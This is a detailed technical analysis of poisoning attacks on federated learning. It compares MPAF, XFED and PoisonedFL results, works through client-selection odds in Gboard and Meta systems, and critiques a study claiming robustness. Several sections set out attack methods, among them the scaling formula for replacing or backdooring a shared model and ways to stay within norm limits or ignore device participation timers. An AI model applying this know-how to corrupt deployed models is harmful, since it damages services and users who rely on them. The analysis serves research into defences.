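Mozaffari and colleagues started with 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10 and selected 25 per round. The table gives the attack impact in points when 10 per cent of all clients, real and fake together, are malicious. The fake-only attack is MPAF. The Multi-Krum rule keeps the updates closest to one another, and the median takes the middle value of each parameter.

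| Aggregation rule | 112 fake | 1 real, 110 fake | 5 real, 106 fake | 100 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Norm bounding (strict limit) | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Assumed cost | $112 | $111 | $500 | $10,000 |

Against Multi-Krum, a single real client is enough to make a harmless attack serious, even though that client had only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten categories. The generator seems to matter a great deal. When the attacker with five real clients reused those clients' original pictures instead of generating new ones, the impact on Multi-Krum fell from 47.8 points to 6.5. If suitable public data exists, the attacker doesn't need to compromise any real clients.

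The damage depends heavily on the task. On FEMNIST, with the same malicious share (340 of 3,400 clients), no attack lowered accuracy by more than 9 points under any of these rules. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Mozaffari and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached during training, whereas Xie and colleagues report the accuracy of the final model. An operator who kept the best version would lose less accuracy than the final figures suggest.

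Mozaffari and colleagues also assume that a hijacked device costs one dollar and that one device in a hundred runs the target application. An attacker who wants 100 real clients must therefore buy 10,000 devices and discard the rest. The hybrid attacker instead installs the application on the other devices and adds synthetic data. These "fake" clients are real cameras or routers with false data on them, so they may pass checks that would expose an emulator.

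### XFED: compromised clients that never communicate

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) reject fake clients as a solution to the problem of scale, because a server that verifies its clients may detect them. They return to compromised devices, but the malware on each device works alone. A botnet that exchanges messages before each round is expensive to run, firewalls may flag its traffic, and the whole attack can fail if its command server does.

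Each infected client first trains normally, then pushes the result in the opposite direction. It estimates how far to push from how much the shared model has moved in recent rounds, aiming to push as far as possible while staying within the range of normal variation. The infected clients don't need to communicate because they all run the same malware and start from the same shared model, so their pushes presumably point in similar directions.

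In the main test on a phone-like system, Mouri and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients on Purchase, 20 per cent of them malicious. The server selected 1 per cent of clients per round for 500 rounds. (The main text gives 50,000 clients for its cross-device tests, but the appendix with these results gives 10,000.) Without an attack, accuracy was 72 to 75 per cent under the rules in the table. The table shows the attack impact in percentage points. FLAME discards updates that look like outliers, and FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean dataset.

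| Aggregation rule | XFED | PoisonedFL | MPAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.7 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| Median | 44.7 | 43.2 | 22.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 61.0 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 40.2 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| FLAME | 71.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| FLTrust | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

XFED does about as well as PoisonedFL against the first four rules and far better against FLAME. It shows that malicious clients don't need to communicate with each other, but not that an attacker can get enough of them. Twenty per cent of this population is 2,000 compromised devices, while a ceiling of 0.01 per cent would allow one. The smallest attack Mouri and colleagues report uses 1 per cent. They point to malware such as Triada and Joker, which spread silently on Android phones, but they don't estimate what share of any app's users such malware has reached. Breaking into real phones is therefore as much of an obstacle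 as before.

The results also conflict with earlier ones. Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL lowered FLTrust's accuracy on Purchase by 46 points, while Mouri and colleagues found a drop of less than 4. For MPAF against Multi-Krum, the drop was 1 point in the earlier paper and 45 in the later one. Training length may explain part of the PoisonedFL difference, because the attack's effect accumulates over rounds. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* gives 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, at least twelve times as many as were run by Mouri and colleagues, who also describe PoisonedFL as very sensitive to its settings. It would be unwise to rely on any single cell of these tables.

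### Can the server keep fake clients out?

The usual answer is that large platforms do not let an attacker register thousands of fake phones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept this for Gboard and Siri, citing a study by Shejwalkar and colleagues that mostly assumed it. Houmansadr is an author of both studies. Google's 2019 paper *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* provides better evidence for Google's own system. Phones take part anonymously, so the system cannot check their owners' accounts and relies instead on attestation of the device and the app.

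Stronger forms of attestation depend on a secret key inside the phone's hardware. The phone uses the key to sign a statement about its software, and the server checks the signature. An emulator on a laptop has no such key, so it fails the check. Google has since replaced SafetyNet with Play Integrity, which can use hardware keys in this way. An emulator could still pass by using a key leaked from a real device, until Google revokes that key. A rooted phone that manages to hide the changes to its software would also pass.

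When attestation works, each client again requires a physical phone, at about 25 dollars apiece. An attacker could still make up 10 per cent of the population of an app with 10,000 genuine users for about 28,000 dollars, so attestation by itself does not make a small population safe. Attestation also limits the attacker's methods, because a phone that legitimately passes the check is running the real app, which will not send the updates that MPAF or PoisonedFL call for. Its owner can only feed it false data. Google's 2019 paper mentions this possibility, describing "content farms" of unmodified phones, but leaves it unsolved.

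Gboard's newer design makes it even harder to attack with fake clients, because training happens on Google's servers. A fake client could not calculate w′ − w or submit it.

Much less is known about smaller deployments. Developers have to add attestation themselves, and the device has to support it, which many cheap cameras and routers probably do not. Companies have little reason to announce that they skip the check, so the share of federated systems without it is unknown. The most exposed systems are likely those with open registration, no attestation and a few thousand users, where a hundred emulated clients would be more than 1 per cent of the population.

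## How often is a malicious client selected?

A compromised or fake phone cannot affect the model until the server selects it. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this the main reason federated learning on phones resists poisoning, because many rounds contain no malicious client when an attacker controls less than 1 per cent of clients. Whether that holds depends on how many clients the server selects per round. Their simulations selected 25 to 50, while Gboard selects 6,500.

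### The odds when selection is uniform

Suppose the server picks n clients at random from a population of N, of which A = M × N are malicious, and every client has the same chance. The number of malicious clients in the cohort then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes how many aces turn up in a hand of cards. The chance of exactly k is

P(k) = C(A, k) · C(N − A, n − k) / C(N, n)

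where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If N is much larger than n, each pick barely changes the odds for the next, and the simpler binomial distribution gives nearly the same answer. Each place in the cohort goes to an honest client with probability 1 − M, so

P(at least one malicious client) ≈ 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

A cohort contains nM malicious clients on average, so over T rounds the server selects malicious clients an average of TnM times, counting repeat selections of the same client.

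| Attacker fraction, M | Cohort, n | Chance of at least one per round | Average number per round | Expected selections in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 39% | 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 250 |
| 1% | 5,000 | practically 100% | 50 | 25,000 |

If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious (M) and the server selects 50 clients per round, a malicious client is selected in one round in 200 on average. Over 500 rounds, the expected number of malicious selections is 2.5, but about 8 per cent of training runs contain none and about 11 per cent contain five or more. With 5,000 clients per round, at least one malicious client is selected in 39 per cent of rounds.

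A larger cohort selects malicious clients more often, but gives each of their updates less weight. One update is 2 per cent of an unweighted average of 50 updates, but only 0.02 per cent of an average of 5,000. On average these two effects cancel out, and the attacker supplies a share M of all updates whatever the cohort size.

Dilution makes a malicious update harmless only if the attacker cannot enlarge it. Under plain averaging, a model poisoner can undo the dilution by multiplying its update by n, and larger cohorts still select malicious clients more often. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested different cohort sizes with 1 per cent of clients malicious. Cohort size made no noticeable difference to most attacks, but larger cohorts made model poisoning under plain averaging more damaging. Random selection therefore does little to protect a system with large cohorts unless the server also limits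 what each client can contribute.

### Cohort sizes in production

According to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google typically used a few hundred phones per round, because adding more brought diminishing returns in training speed. Differential privacy later led Google to use more phones per round, because a larger cohort lets it add more noise for the same accuracy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty keyboard models, most of them trained with at least 6,500 phones in every round. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Meta trained a language model on a population of about 100 million devices, with between 130 and 2,600 of them working at once.

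| Setting | Clients per round | Chance of at least one at M = 0.01% | At M = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues' simulations (upper end) | 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Google in 2019 (taking "a few hundred" as 300) | 300 | 3.0% | 26% |
| Meta's largest test | 2,600 | 23% | 93% |
| Gboard in 2023 | 6,500 | 48% | 99.9% |

The critics' explanation fits their own simulations much better than it fits Gboard. Over 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, an attacker who controls one phone in ten thousand would expect those phones to be selected 1,950 times, across about 1,430 of the rounds. Gboard may still be as robust as the critics say, but the reason would have to be its cap on the length of updates.

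The same number of hijacked phones gets into a far larger share of rounds when the population is small. Xu and colleagues estimate that 830,000 phones were available for the next-word model for Portugal and 16.6 million for the one for Brazil. If an attacker hijacked 100 phones, at least one of them would be selected in about 54 per cent of rounds in Portugal and 4 per cent in Brazil. Over the whole of training, the hijacked phones would be selected about 415 times in 530 rounds in Portugal and 141 times in 3,600 rounds in Brazil.

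### Fixed attackers and random selection

Many attack papers do not model client selection and instead place a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, criticise this practice. For a given share of malicious clients in the population, it exaggerates the threat more when the cohort is small. Placing one attacker in every cohort of 50 matches the average under random selection if 2 per cent of the population is malicious. If only 0.01 per cent is malicious, one attacker per round is 200 times the expected number. With the same 0.01 per cent and a cohort of 5,000, it is twice the expected number.

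Chen and colleagues illustrate their criticism with two calculations, both for a simulation in which the server selects 10 of 100 clients. In the first, they calculate that an attacker needs at least 71 malicious clients to have a 99 per cent probability of getting at least four into a round. That figure comes from the binomial distribution, and the exact hypergeometric calculation gives 69.

The number of malicious clients needed is high largely because of the 99 per cent requirement. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, a cohort of ten contains four on average, and about 63 per cent of cohorts contain at least four. But a realistic attacker would control far fewer than 40 per cent of clients. With 10 malicious clients, at least four are selected in only 0.8 per cent of rounds, or about four rounds in 500. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that we can learn little about random selection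 from an experiment with four attackers in every cohort of ten.

Their second calculation is misleading. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent, and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that the server selects one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker with several clients doesn't need the same one each time. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that a cohort contains at least one is

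1 − C(90, 10)/C(100, 10) ≈ 0.67

and the chance of this happening five times in a row is 0.67⁵, or about 13 per cent. That is more than ten thousand times their figure. In a training run of 500 rounds, a stretch of five attacked rounds somewhere is practically certain.

At realistic malicious fractions, the chance of selecting an attacker in every round again depends on cohort size. If M is 0.01 per cent and each round has 50 clients, the chance that five given rounds all contain an attacker is about three in a trillion. With 6,500 clients per round, the chance is 2.5 per cent, rising to over 99 per cent if M is 0.1 per cent. An attack that needs a malicious client in nearly every round, such as PoisonedFL, is therefore implausible against small cohorts drawn from a huge population but quite possible against large cohorts.

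Chen and colleagues' own experiments randomly select 10 of 100 clients per round, with 1 to 10 per cent of clients malicious, and they call these settings practical. Yet at least one malicious client is selected in 10 to 67 per cent of rounds, and each one selected makes up a tenth of the cohort. The malicious fractions are also 100 to 1,000 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. The experiments don't isolate the effect of random selection either. The "ideal" and "practical" settings differ in how much the clients vary in data, computing power and connection quality, so any of these could explain why attacks became less reliable.

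### How real selection departs from uniform

Google's 2019 system chose phones at random, but only from those that had connected to the server and were charging, idle and on wi-fi. Xu and colleagues write that such a system has limited control over sampling. Because they could not guarantee uniform selection, they chose a differential privacy method that does not require it. Calculations of poisoning risk still usually assume that clients are selected uniformly.

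**Availability.** In a mostly American population, the number of participating phones varied fourfold between the quietest and busiest times of day. If participation reflects availability, an attacker that keeps its phones plugged in and idle around the clock has about four times as large a share of the pool at the quietest hour as at the busiest.

Selection can be uneven, as it was for the Japanese Gboard model that Daly and colleagues trained on the older system. Training took 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, or 19.5 million places in total. Uniform selection would have reached about 15 million of the 35.5 million available phones, but only 8.5 million contributed, about 2.3 times each on average. Some of the others may have had no suitable text, but Daly and colleagues also report that the server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An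 attacker with 3,550 phones would control 0.01 per cent of the available phones. If all 3,550 contributed, they would make up 0.04 per cent of the phones that did.

Google's server selected about 30 per cent more phones than it needed, then ignored the slowest. An attacker who skips training and sends a prepared update can always reply in time, which could make its share of the accepted updates up to 1.3 times as large. But Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs extra computation, or who waits to see other clients' updates, may miss the deadline. At Meta, the slow devices tended to have the most training examples, so discarding them removed honest clients that would have carried extra weight in federated averaging.

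The privacy guarantee is stronger if each phone contributes rarely, so Gboard phones had to wait 48 to 144 hours before taking part again. In the models that Xu and colleagues list, this limited each phone to between two and eight contributions, with a minimum gap of 54 to 909 rounds between them, depending on the model.

The phone itself enforces these limits, which makes them weaker against poisoning. Xu and colleagues put the timer on the device. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes a general version in which each client records when it last took part and stays out until enough steps have passed. Meta's software also keeps the participation history on the device. An attacker who only supplies false data to unmodified software is still bound by the limit, but one who controls the phone's software can presumably ignore it. The server may have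 trouble detecting this, because phones take part anonymously. The privacy guarantee isn't affected in the same way, since Xu and colleagues promise it only to well-behaved clients.

A phone that ignored the limit could be selected far more often. The 2019 paper describes tens of thousands of phones announcing themselves in a given time window, and the server tells those it rejects when to come back. Suppose that 30,000 phones are waiting, the server picks 500, and a hijacked phone rejoins for every round regardless. It would be selected 50 times on average in 3,000 rounds, whereas Gboard's timers allowed an honest phone at most eight selections. These numbers are illustrative, and Google may have other ways to block repeated connections. Still, for model poisoning, M should be the attacker's share of the phones waiting to be selected, which could be many times its share of installations.

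Google's newer design removes most of these advantages, because the server has all the uploads before training starts and can use each about equally often. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of contributions from one client fell from eight to three, and the minimum gap between them rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. A phone that is always plugged in gets no extra turns once the uploads are in, so an attacker would have to get extra uploads accepted instead.

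**Asynchronous training.** Meta's system can also run without rounds. Each device sends its update when it is ready, another device takes its place, and the server changes the model once it has received a set number of updates. The formula for the chance of at least one attacker still works if n is that number. If the server waits for fewer updates, each change to the model is less likely to include an attacker's update, but the server makes more changes. The expected number of malicious updates depends only on M and the total number of updates, so with M at 0.01 per cent, a million updates include about 100 malicious ones whatever the value of n.

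Timing can still help the attacker, because the server gives less weight to updates based on an old version of the model. Honest training times at Meta varied by more than a factor of 100, so some honest updates arrive late and lose weight. An attacker who skips training can reply immediately and keep full weight.

### Robust aggregation with sampled cohorts

Aggregation rules that filter out suspicious updates add another requirement: the cohort must not contain more malicious clients than the rule can tolerate. Even a rule that works well for the whole population can fail if the server happens to draw a bad cohort. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how large the cohort must be to avoid this. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in computer science for participants that may behave arbitrarily badly.)

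In their simplest case, the server selects one client per round. The attacker fully controls any round in which a malicious client is selected, so training is safe only if every selected client is honest. The probability of this is (1 − M)ᵀ, where M is the fraction of clients that are malicious and T is the number of rounds. Over 500 rounds, it is 95 per cent when M is 0.01 per cent, but only 0.7 per cent when M is 1 per cent.

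For larger cohorts, let q be the share of malicious updates that the rule tolerates, which must be more than M and less than one half. The chance that one cohort exceeds q is at most e^(−n·D), where

D = q·ln(q/M) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − M))

D measures how far q lies above the share that the server would draw on average. Over T rounds, the chance of at least one bad cohort is at most T·e^(−n·D). To keep every round safe with probability p, it is therefore enough that

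n ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D

Because q must correspond to a whole number of clients, Allouah and colleagues use a slightly stricter formula to find the smallest safe cohort. For 150 clients with 15 malicious, 500 rounds and p = 99 per cent, it gives 26 clients per round. The rule must then tolerate 11 malicious clients out of 26, or 42 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the population is malicious. In their experiment with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training on handwritten characters failed whenever the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

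This danger mainly affects small simulations with many attackers. If M is 0.01 per cent, the same formula requires only six clients per round. Even if always-available phones raised the attacker's effective share thirtyfold, to 0.3 per cent, eight clients would be enough. No production system described above comes close to drawing a malicious majority by chance.

Larger cohorts still help a server that uses a robust rule, because the error that attackers cause grows with the share of malicious updates the rule must tolerate. With M at 0.01 per cent and 500 rounds, a server with a cohort of 50 needs a rule that tolerates one malicious client, or 2 per cent of the cohort, to be safe in about 99 per cent of training runs. With a cohort of 5,000, it needs a rule that tolerates five, or 0.1 per cent, to be equally safe. Although a larger cohort gives a model poisoner more opportunities under plain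 averaging, it makes an unusually bad round less likely under a robust rule.

Allouah and colleagues also found a point beyond which larger cohorts bring little benefit. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them malicious, that point is about 190 clients per round. When 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious, their formula gives about 366,000, far more than any system selects, so in theory production servers could still gain from larger cohorts.

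The theory assumes that the server selects clients uniformly and knows an upper limit on the number of malicious ones, but it is more realistic than some earlier work. Allouah and colleagues note that Data and Diggavi (2021) assumed that malicious clients make up less than a third of every cohort. Allouah and colleagues also discuss a method by Malinovsky and colleagues (2023) that limits the damage even when malicious clients form a majority. Its analysis requires some rounds in which every client takes part, which is feasible for a group of hospitals but not for millions of phones that are available only while they charge.

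## What can malicious clients do under plain averaging?

Plain averaging weights each of the n updates by 1/n, but an attacker who controls a client's software can multiply that client's update by n to cancel the division. The formula sets no limit on this factor, so the attacker could also use a far larger one.

### Replacing the shared model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, worked out how one client can swap the shared model for a model of the attacker's choice. Their server computes

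w_new = w + (η/N)·(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round. If η = N/n, this is plain averaging. The attacker trains its own version of the model, X, and wants w_new to equal X. Solving for the one update under the attacker's control gives

u = (N/η)·(X − w) − S ≈ (N/η)·(X − w)

where S is the sum of the honest updates. The attacker can usually ignore S, because once the model is nearly finished the honest clients pull in different directions and their updates mostly cancel out. Under plain averaging, the factor N/η is simply n.

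Suppose an attacker controls one client in a cohort of 100 and wants to move a parameter from 2.0 to 1.4. The malicious client sends an update of 100 × (−0.6) = −60. If the honest updates cancel out, the parameter ends at 1.4. If the 99 honest updates average +0.05 instead, it ends at about 1.45, so the attacker can get close to the target without knowing the honest updates.

The factor can be larger than the number of clients selected in a round. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the server selected 10 of 100 clients and η was 1. Each round therefore moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the selected clients' models, and the attacker needed a factor of 100. An attacker who doesn't know N or η can raise the factor from round to round and test the resulting model, but only if the server keeps selecting the attacker's clients. A factor that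 is too small still moves the global model part of the way towards the attacker's model.

An attacker who wants the new model to work normally apart from a hidden behaviour needs roughly the right scaling factor, but one who only wants to break the model can use a much larger factor, as MPAF does with the same expression.

Scaling makes a large difference. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains on doctored data but doesn't scale the update. Averaging cancelled most of that contribution, later training soon erased the rest, and the attack became much weaker as the cohort grew. Model replacement does not depend on cohort size, because its scaling factor grows with the cohort.

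According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model replacement works in any round, though it works better late in training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, with attackers waiting until the model is close to convergence. Timing the attack this way is difficult on phones, since an attacker cannot choose when the server selects its clients, but an attacker who just wants to ruin the model has no reason to wait.

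### Any fixed weighting has the same weakness

An older theorem shows that the problem isn't specific to equal weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered every rule that combines the updates as a weighted sum,

F = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where no weight λ is zero. Let U be any result the attacker would like, and let the attacker control client n. That client sends

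uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁)/λₙ

and substituting this into the sum gives F = U. That is the whole proof. Reducing a client's weight to a thousandth only means that the attacker has to multiply by a thousand. A weight of zero would work, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which client is malicious.

From this they conclude that a single arbitrary client can prevent training from converging. This assumes that every machine reports in every round, as in a data centre, and that the attacker sees all the other updates. Seeing the updates matters little, as the example with −60 shows, but taking part in every round matters a great deal. When a server samples phones, by the theorem, the attacker fully controls the rounds in which the server selects a malicious client and has no control of the others.

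### Why false data gives less leverage

An attacker who can only falsify data cannot multiply the update, because the phone's own software computes it. The max function was a toy example of how this limits the attack, and a similar limit applies to ordinary classifiers.

A character-recognition model adds a constant to its score for the letter A. For each training image, the gradient for this constant is the probability that the model assigns to A, minus 1 if the label is A, so it lies between −1 and 1 even when the label is false. With a step size of 0.1, an honest client that takes ten training steps can move the constant by at most 1. A client with 100 times as much data takes 1,000 steps and can move it by at most 100. In practice it would move much less, because the gradient shrinks as the model learns the false labels. A model poisoner isn't bound by these limits, because it can write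 in a value such as 10²⁰ directly.

A data poisoner therefore gains influence mainly by using more data. More data may help by adding training steps, which makes the client's update longer, and, in standard federated averaging, by giving that update a larger weight. In a cohort of 50, one client with 100 times the usual amount of data would have 67 per cent of the total weight, but in a cohort of 5,000 it would have only 2 per cent. The averaging rule that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe takes only the updates as input, so their results probably include the effect of longer updates but not of larger weights.

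Some researchers think that false data can do more than this. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) cites *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025), whose title suggests that an attacker could choose a harmful gradient first and then search for data that produces something close to it. The limit on the gradient would still apply, but the attacker would do far more harm within it than by swapping labels. However, the search needs the current model, which the data poisoner in the critics' threat model never sees.

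### The simulations behind "highly robust"

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on three datasets.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | Photographs, 10 classes | Shopping records, 100 classes |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Examples per honest client | About 20 | 50 | About 37 |
| Model | LeNet, a small image network | VGG9, a deeper image network | Fully connected, one hidden layer |
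| Cohort | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

FEMNIST has 3,400 writers. To get closer to the size of a production system, the researchers split each writer's characters into ten unequal parts and treated each part as a client.

Their data poisoners flip labels. In the static version, the attacker reverses the numbering of the classes, so that the first class becomes the last. In the dynamic version, the attacker trains a substitute model on whatever honest data it has and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. Which version does more damage depends on the dataset. On FEMNIST, the dynamic version was less effective when the substitute's architecture differed from the shared model's, which is the more realistic case.

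To get enough false data, the attacker pools the examples of all its clients, adds copies with random noise, and flips all the labels. In the main experiments with plain averaging, each malicious client trained on 20,000 false examples for FEMNIST and Purchase, and on 50,000 for CIFAR-10. For FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, that is a thousand times what an honest client holds and ten times the study's own limit for what is practical. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client had as many images as all the honest clients together.

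The model poisoners use gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training so that each step increases the model's error on ordinary data. They then multiply the resulting update by a huge constant such as 10²⁰. Without a defence, every model poisoning attack in the study reduces to this, so the researchers report a single result for all of them.

The introduction to the study gives these accuracies under plain averaging, in per cent:

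| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, M = 0.1% | Model poisoning, M = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

For FEMNIST, the introduction reports accuracy losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning. The results section reports losses of about 5 and 2 points respectively, from an accuracy of 82.3 per cent without an attack, so the two sections also differ on which attack is worse. An accidental swap of the two attacks in the results section would explain the data poisoning figure but not the model poisoning figure. Both sets of numbers are still in the version accepted for the 2022 IEEE symposium, and Shejwalkar's dissertation repeats the losses of 2 and 5 points.

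The Purchase figures don't match either. The appendix gives an accuracy of 81.2 per cent without an attack, lower than the 85.3 per cent the introduction reports for a poisoned model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also describe the effect of large amounts of false data on FEMNIST in two ways. In one place, they report a loss of about 5 points with a thousand times the honest amount of data and 0.1 per cent of clients malicious. In another, they call the effect of that same amount negligible for any malicious share up to 1 per cent, even under plain averaging. These statements conflict unless a loss of 5 points counts as negligible.

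The losses reported in the introduction, 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase, are significant by the study's own standard. To show why untargeted attacks matter, the researchers give the example of FEMNIST accuracy falling from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82, and call such a drop significant for a production system. Even the published numbers support the description "highly robust" much better for data poisoning than for model poisoning.

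### What the highest accuracy leaves out

The study's scoring method is a bigger problem than the inconsistent figures. The study defines accuracy under attack as the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, and attack impact compares this with the highest accuracy in a run without an attack. A model that climbs to 81 per cent by round 140, then collapses to random guessing and stays there until round 500, would still score 81 per cent.

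Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such a collapse, writing that under plain averaging, model poisoning prevents any further learning as soon as the server selects a single compromised client. Rounding helps explain why the honest clients can't repair the damage. If gradient ascent would have moved a parameter by 1, scaling the update by 10²⁰ and averaging it over 50 clients moves the parameter by 2 × 10¹⁸ instead. Adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are more than a hundred billion apart, so adding an honest client's correction of 0.1 leaves the parameter unchanged. Calculations with such parameters would also soon exceed the largest number the format can hold.

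These two facts suggest that the reported accuracy under model poisoning is mostly the model's accuracy before its first malicious update. This is an inference, because the study does not report the final accuracy of these runs. It does, however, describe the final model as converging with high accuracy.

For FEMNIST, with M at 0.01 per cent and cohorts of 50, half of all training runs would include a malicious client by round 139, and about 92 per cent would include at least one within 500 rounds. If the inference holds, a reported loss of 2 or even 10 points is therefore compatible with a ruined final model in more than nine runs out of ten.

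Luck would also have a large effect on the score. In a quarter of runs, the first malicious update would arrive by round 58, when the model has had little training. In another quarter, it would arrive after round 277 or never. This alone could make two batches of runs differ by several points, which might explain why the study reports losses of both 2 and 10 points for the same attack.

The same explanation fits the finding that model poisoning did more damage with larger cohorts, since a larger cohort tends to bring in a malicious client sooner. It also fits a result on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent of clients malicious, where the attack impact grew when honest clients had more data, even though more data should improve the honest updates. Shejwalkar attributes this to the difficulty of the task. A simpler explanation is that more than half of such runs would include a malicious client within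 three rounds. The attacked model then never learns much, regardless of how much data honest clients have, while accuracy without an attack keeps rising with more data, so the gap between the two accuracies widens.

If this is right, small cohorts delay the collapse, which raises the score, but they don't make plain averaging robust to model poisoning. With 5,000 clients per round and the same M, the server would select a malicious client after two or three rounds on average, and fewer than one run in a hundred would go ten rounds without selecting one. Even the best model from a typical run would have had almost no training, so the study's score, though lenient, would probably still show a severe loss.

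The results therefore contradict Blanchard and colleagues less than the critics claim. Both groups agree that one malicious client can take over any round of plain averaging it joins. The simulations also show that, with small cohorts and very few attackers, training may produce a fairly good model before a malicious client takes over a round.

The objection is much weaker for data poisoning. A mislabelled dataset produces a bounded update, which later honest rounds can undo, and the study notes that the effect of such attacks may fade quickly. The highest accuracy in a run still overstates how well the model withstands the attack, but it is unlikely to hide a collapse. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that realistic amounts of false data do little harm under plain averaging.

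### A tenth of a client

It is also unclear how the CIFAR-10 result for model poisoning was produced, because 0.01 per cent of the simulation's 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. On Purchase, with 5,000 clients, it is half a client. Only FEMNIST has enough clients for that percentage to give at least one malicious client, and there it gives three or four. Neither the appendix on the experimental set-up nor the corresponding part of Shejwalkar's dissertation explains how the simulations handled fractions of a client, although the dissertation plots a value at 0.01 per cent for all three datasets.

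The attacker count may have been rounded up to one client. On CIFAR-10, the true attacker fraction would then be 0.1 per cent, ten times the labelled value. The server would select that client in one round in 40 on average, and half of the runs would include it by round 28. By then, the selected clients would have processed about 70,000 images, or 1.4 passes through the training set. The model is unlikely to have reached the reported 82.9 per cent accuracy so quickly, since it needs 1,000 rounds to reach 86.6. Rounding down is even less likely, because a run with no attacker should not lose 3.7 points.

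The researchers could also have given each place in the cohort a 0.01 per cent chance of being filled by a malicious client. The first malicious update would then typically arrive around round 277, which fits a loss of a few points. Or they could have included one malicious client in a tenth of the runs and averaged the results of all the runs, so that a loss of 37 points in the attacked runs would appear as 3.7.

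The score means something different under each method. With random places, almost every run collapses, and the score records how far the model got before that. With averaging over runs, nine models in ten are unaffected and the tenth is very bad. Until someone establishes which method the researchers used, the CIFAR-10 and Purchase results at 0.01 per cent are weak evidence about an attacker of that size. The data poisoning results don't have this problem, because 0.1 per cent is a whole number of clients on all three datasets.

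### What saved models and a size check would change

A company that saves the model after every round could release the best version even if a later one collapsed, so the highest accuracy across rounds is a sensible measure for that company. It could also return to the last good version, discard the bad round and select a new cohort. An update multiplied by 10²⁰ is easy to notice because the resulting model fails any test.

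Going back to a saved model is a good remedy only when attacks are rare. With cohorts of 50 and M at 0.01 per cent, the company would lose one round in 200. With cohorts of 5,000, it would lose 39 per cent of its rounds and need about 1.6 times as many in total, which is bearable. But if M were 0.1 per cent, fewer than one in a hundred cohorts of 5,000 would be free of malicious clients, and training would take about 150 times as long.

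A careful attacker would also avoid such an obvious collapse, and could use the replacement formula to install a model only three points worse than the current one. To catch this, the server would have to distinguish the drop from normal variation between rounds. With small cohorts, the honest clients would have about 200 rounds to repair the damage before the next attack, but with 5,000 clients per round they would have only two or three.

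Checking the size of updates addresses the cause more directly. Even under secure aggregation, the server sees the total and could reject one that is implausibly long. The protocol's numbers wrap around, so the encoding would not preserve a factor of 10²⁰ anyway. But a malicious client could still choose where the total ends up within the permitted range, so wrapping alone does not stop that client from controlling the round.

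A limit on each client's update takes much of that control away. If the server accepts no update longer than L, the attacker can multiply X − w by at most

L / ‖X − w‖

where ‖X − w‖ is the length of the update before scaling. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use this formula for an attacker who wants to stay just inside such a limit. To replace the model completely, a single client needs a factor of n, so it can only install a model that lies within L/n of the current one. In a cohort of 6,500, that is 1/6,500 of the longest step the server allows any client to propose.

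## How much do other aggregation rules help?

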